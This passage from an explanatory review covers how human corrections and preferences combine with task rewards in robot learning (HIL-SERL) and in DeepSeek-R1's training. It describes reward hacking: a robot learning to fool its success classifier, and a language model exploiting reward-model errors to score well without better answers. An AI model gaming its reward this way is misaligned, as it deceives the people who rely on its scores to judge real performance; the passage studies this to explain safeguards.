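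They also warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the robot overestimate its values and can destabilise learning. The formula above should prevent that, since it estimates how well the robot's own policy would do next. But early in training the network has seen few of the robot's own actions in those situations, so it probably generalises from the operator's successful ones. The values then reflect what the operator could achieve from there, which is more than the robot can yet do.

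The task reward here is partly human, since people supplied the examples of success and failure. They typically supplied about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and the network trained on these images was more than 95 per cent accurate on test data. A robot that maximises the network's output could still learn to produce an image that the network wrongly classifies as success. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples where necessary to correct such errors.

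More recent work builds on this system. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several methods that use human corrections and reinforcement learning to fine-tune vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the operator's corrections to shape the value network and compares the result with HIL-SERL on five real tasks. Shaping the value network this way makes more use of each correction, but it also makes the value estimates depend on human judgement, so a persistent mistake by the operator may be harder to undo.

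### Checked answers and preferences in language models

A language model's actions are the words it writes, and its reward usually comes when the answer is complete. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution. A poem has no known solution to check against, so for requests like this developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

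The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a combination of both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the final stage of reinforcement learning, its formula is

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward.

The first two reward terms apply to different questions, so they are not added together for the same answer. Answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems receive rewards based on checks of correctness and format. Answers to general requests receive a preference score from a reward model, for either helpfulness or safety, plus a format reward. The preference score therefore cannot compensate for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Training on general requests can still change how the model answers mathematics problems, because one network handles both.

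The third term is a true case of adding a human preference to a checked reward. Earlier models had mixed English and Chinese in their reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. If a correct answer earns 1, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time but uses the intended language for 60 per cent of its words averages 1.5. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and uses only the intended language averages 1.8, so the less accurate model earns more reward. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly reduced performance but kept it because people find the result easier to read.

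The learning algorithm also affects how much each signal counts. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The program subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. A reward model that gives every answer an extra 5 points therefore has no effect, so the generous trainer who ruined reward addition in the A–B task would be harmless here. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small preferences. If all 16 answers are correct, but eight are entirely in the intended language and eight are only 98 per cent in it, that difference counts as much as the difference between right and wrong does when eight answers are wrong.

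DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. For the same reason, it did not use neural reward models for reasoning problems.

This timing reverses the fading schedules for action biasing and control sharing, in which the trainer is a temporary guide to a goal already defined by the task reward. DeepSeek wanted the finished model to be helpful and harmless as well as correct, so human preference was part of the goal, and the behaviour that scores best on checked answers alone would not have met it.

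The general requests have no separate task reward whose optimum a method could preserve. Bahrpeyma argues that safety therefore means something different here. A designer can prove that the bonuses in potential-based shaping cancel, but the safety of a learned preference reward depends on whether the reward model still predicts people's judgements once training has changed the answers it scores. Limiting the number of steps gives the language model less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors, but does not correct them.

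People were also only indirectly involved in DeepSeek's helpfulness score. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers randomised. DeepSeek trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs that showed a clear difference. If DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose answers that people would not, repeating the comparison would not have revealed the error, and the reward model would have learned it as a human preference.
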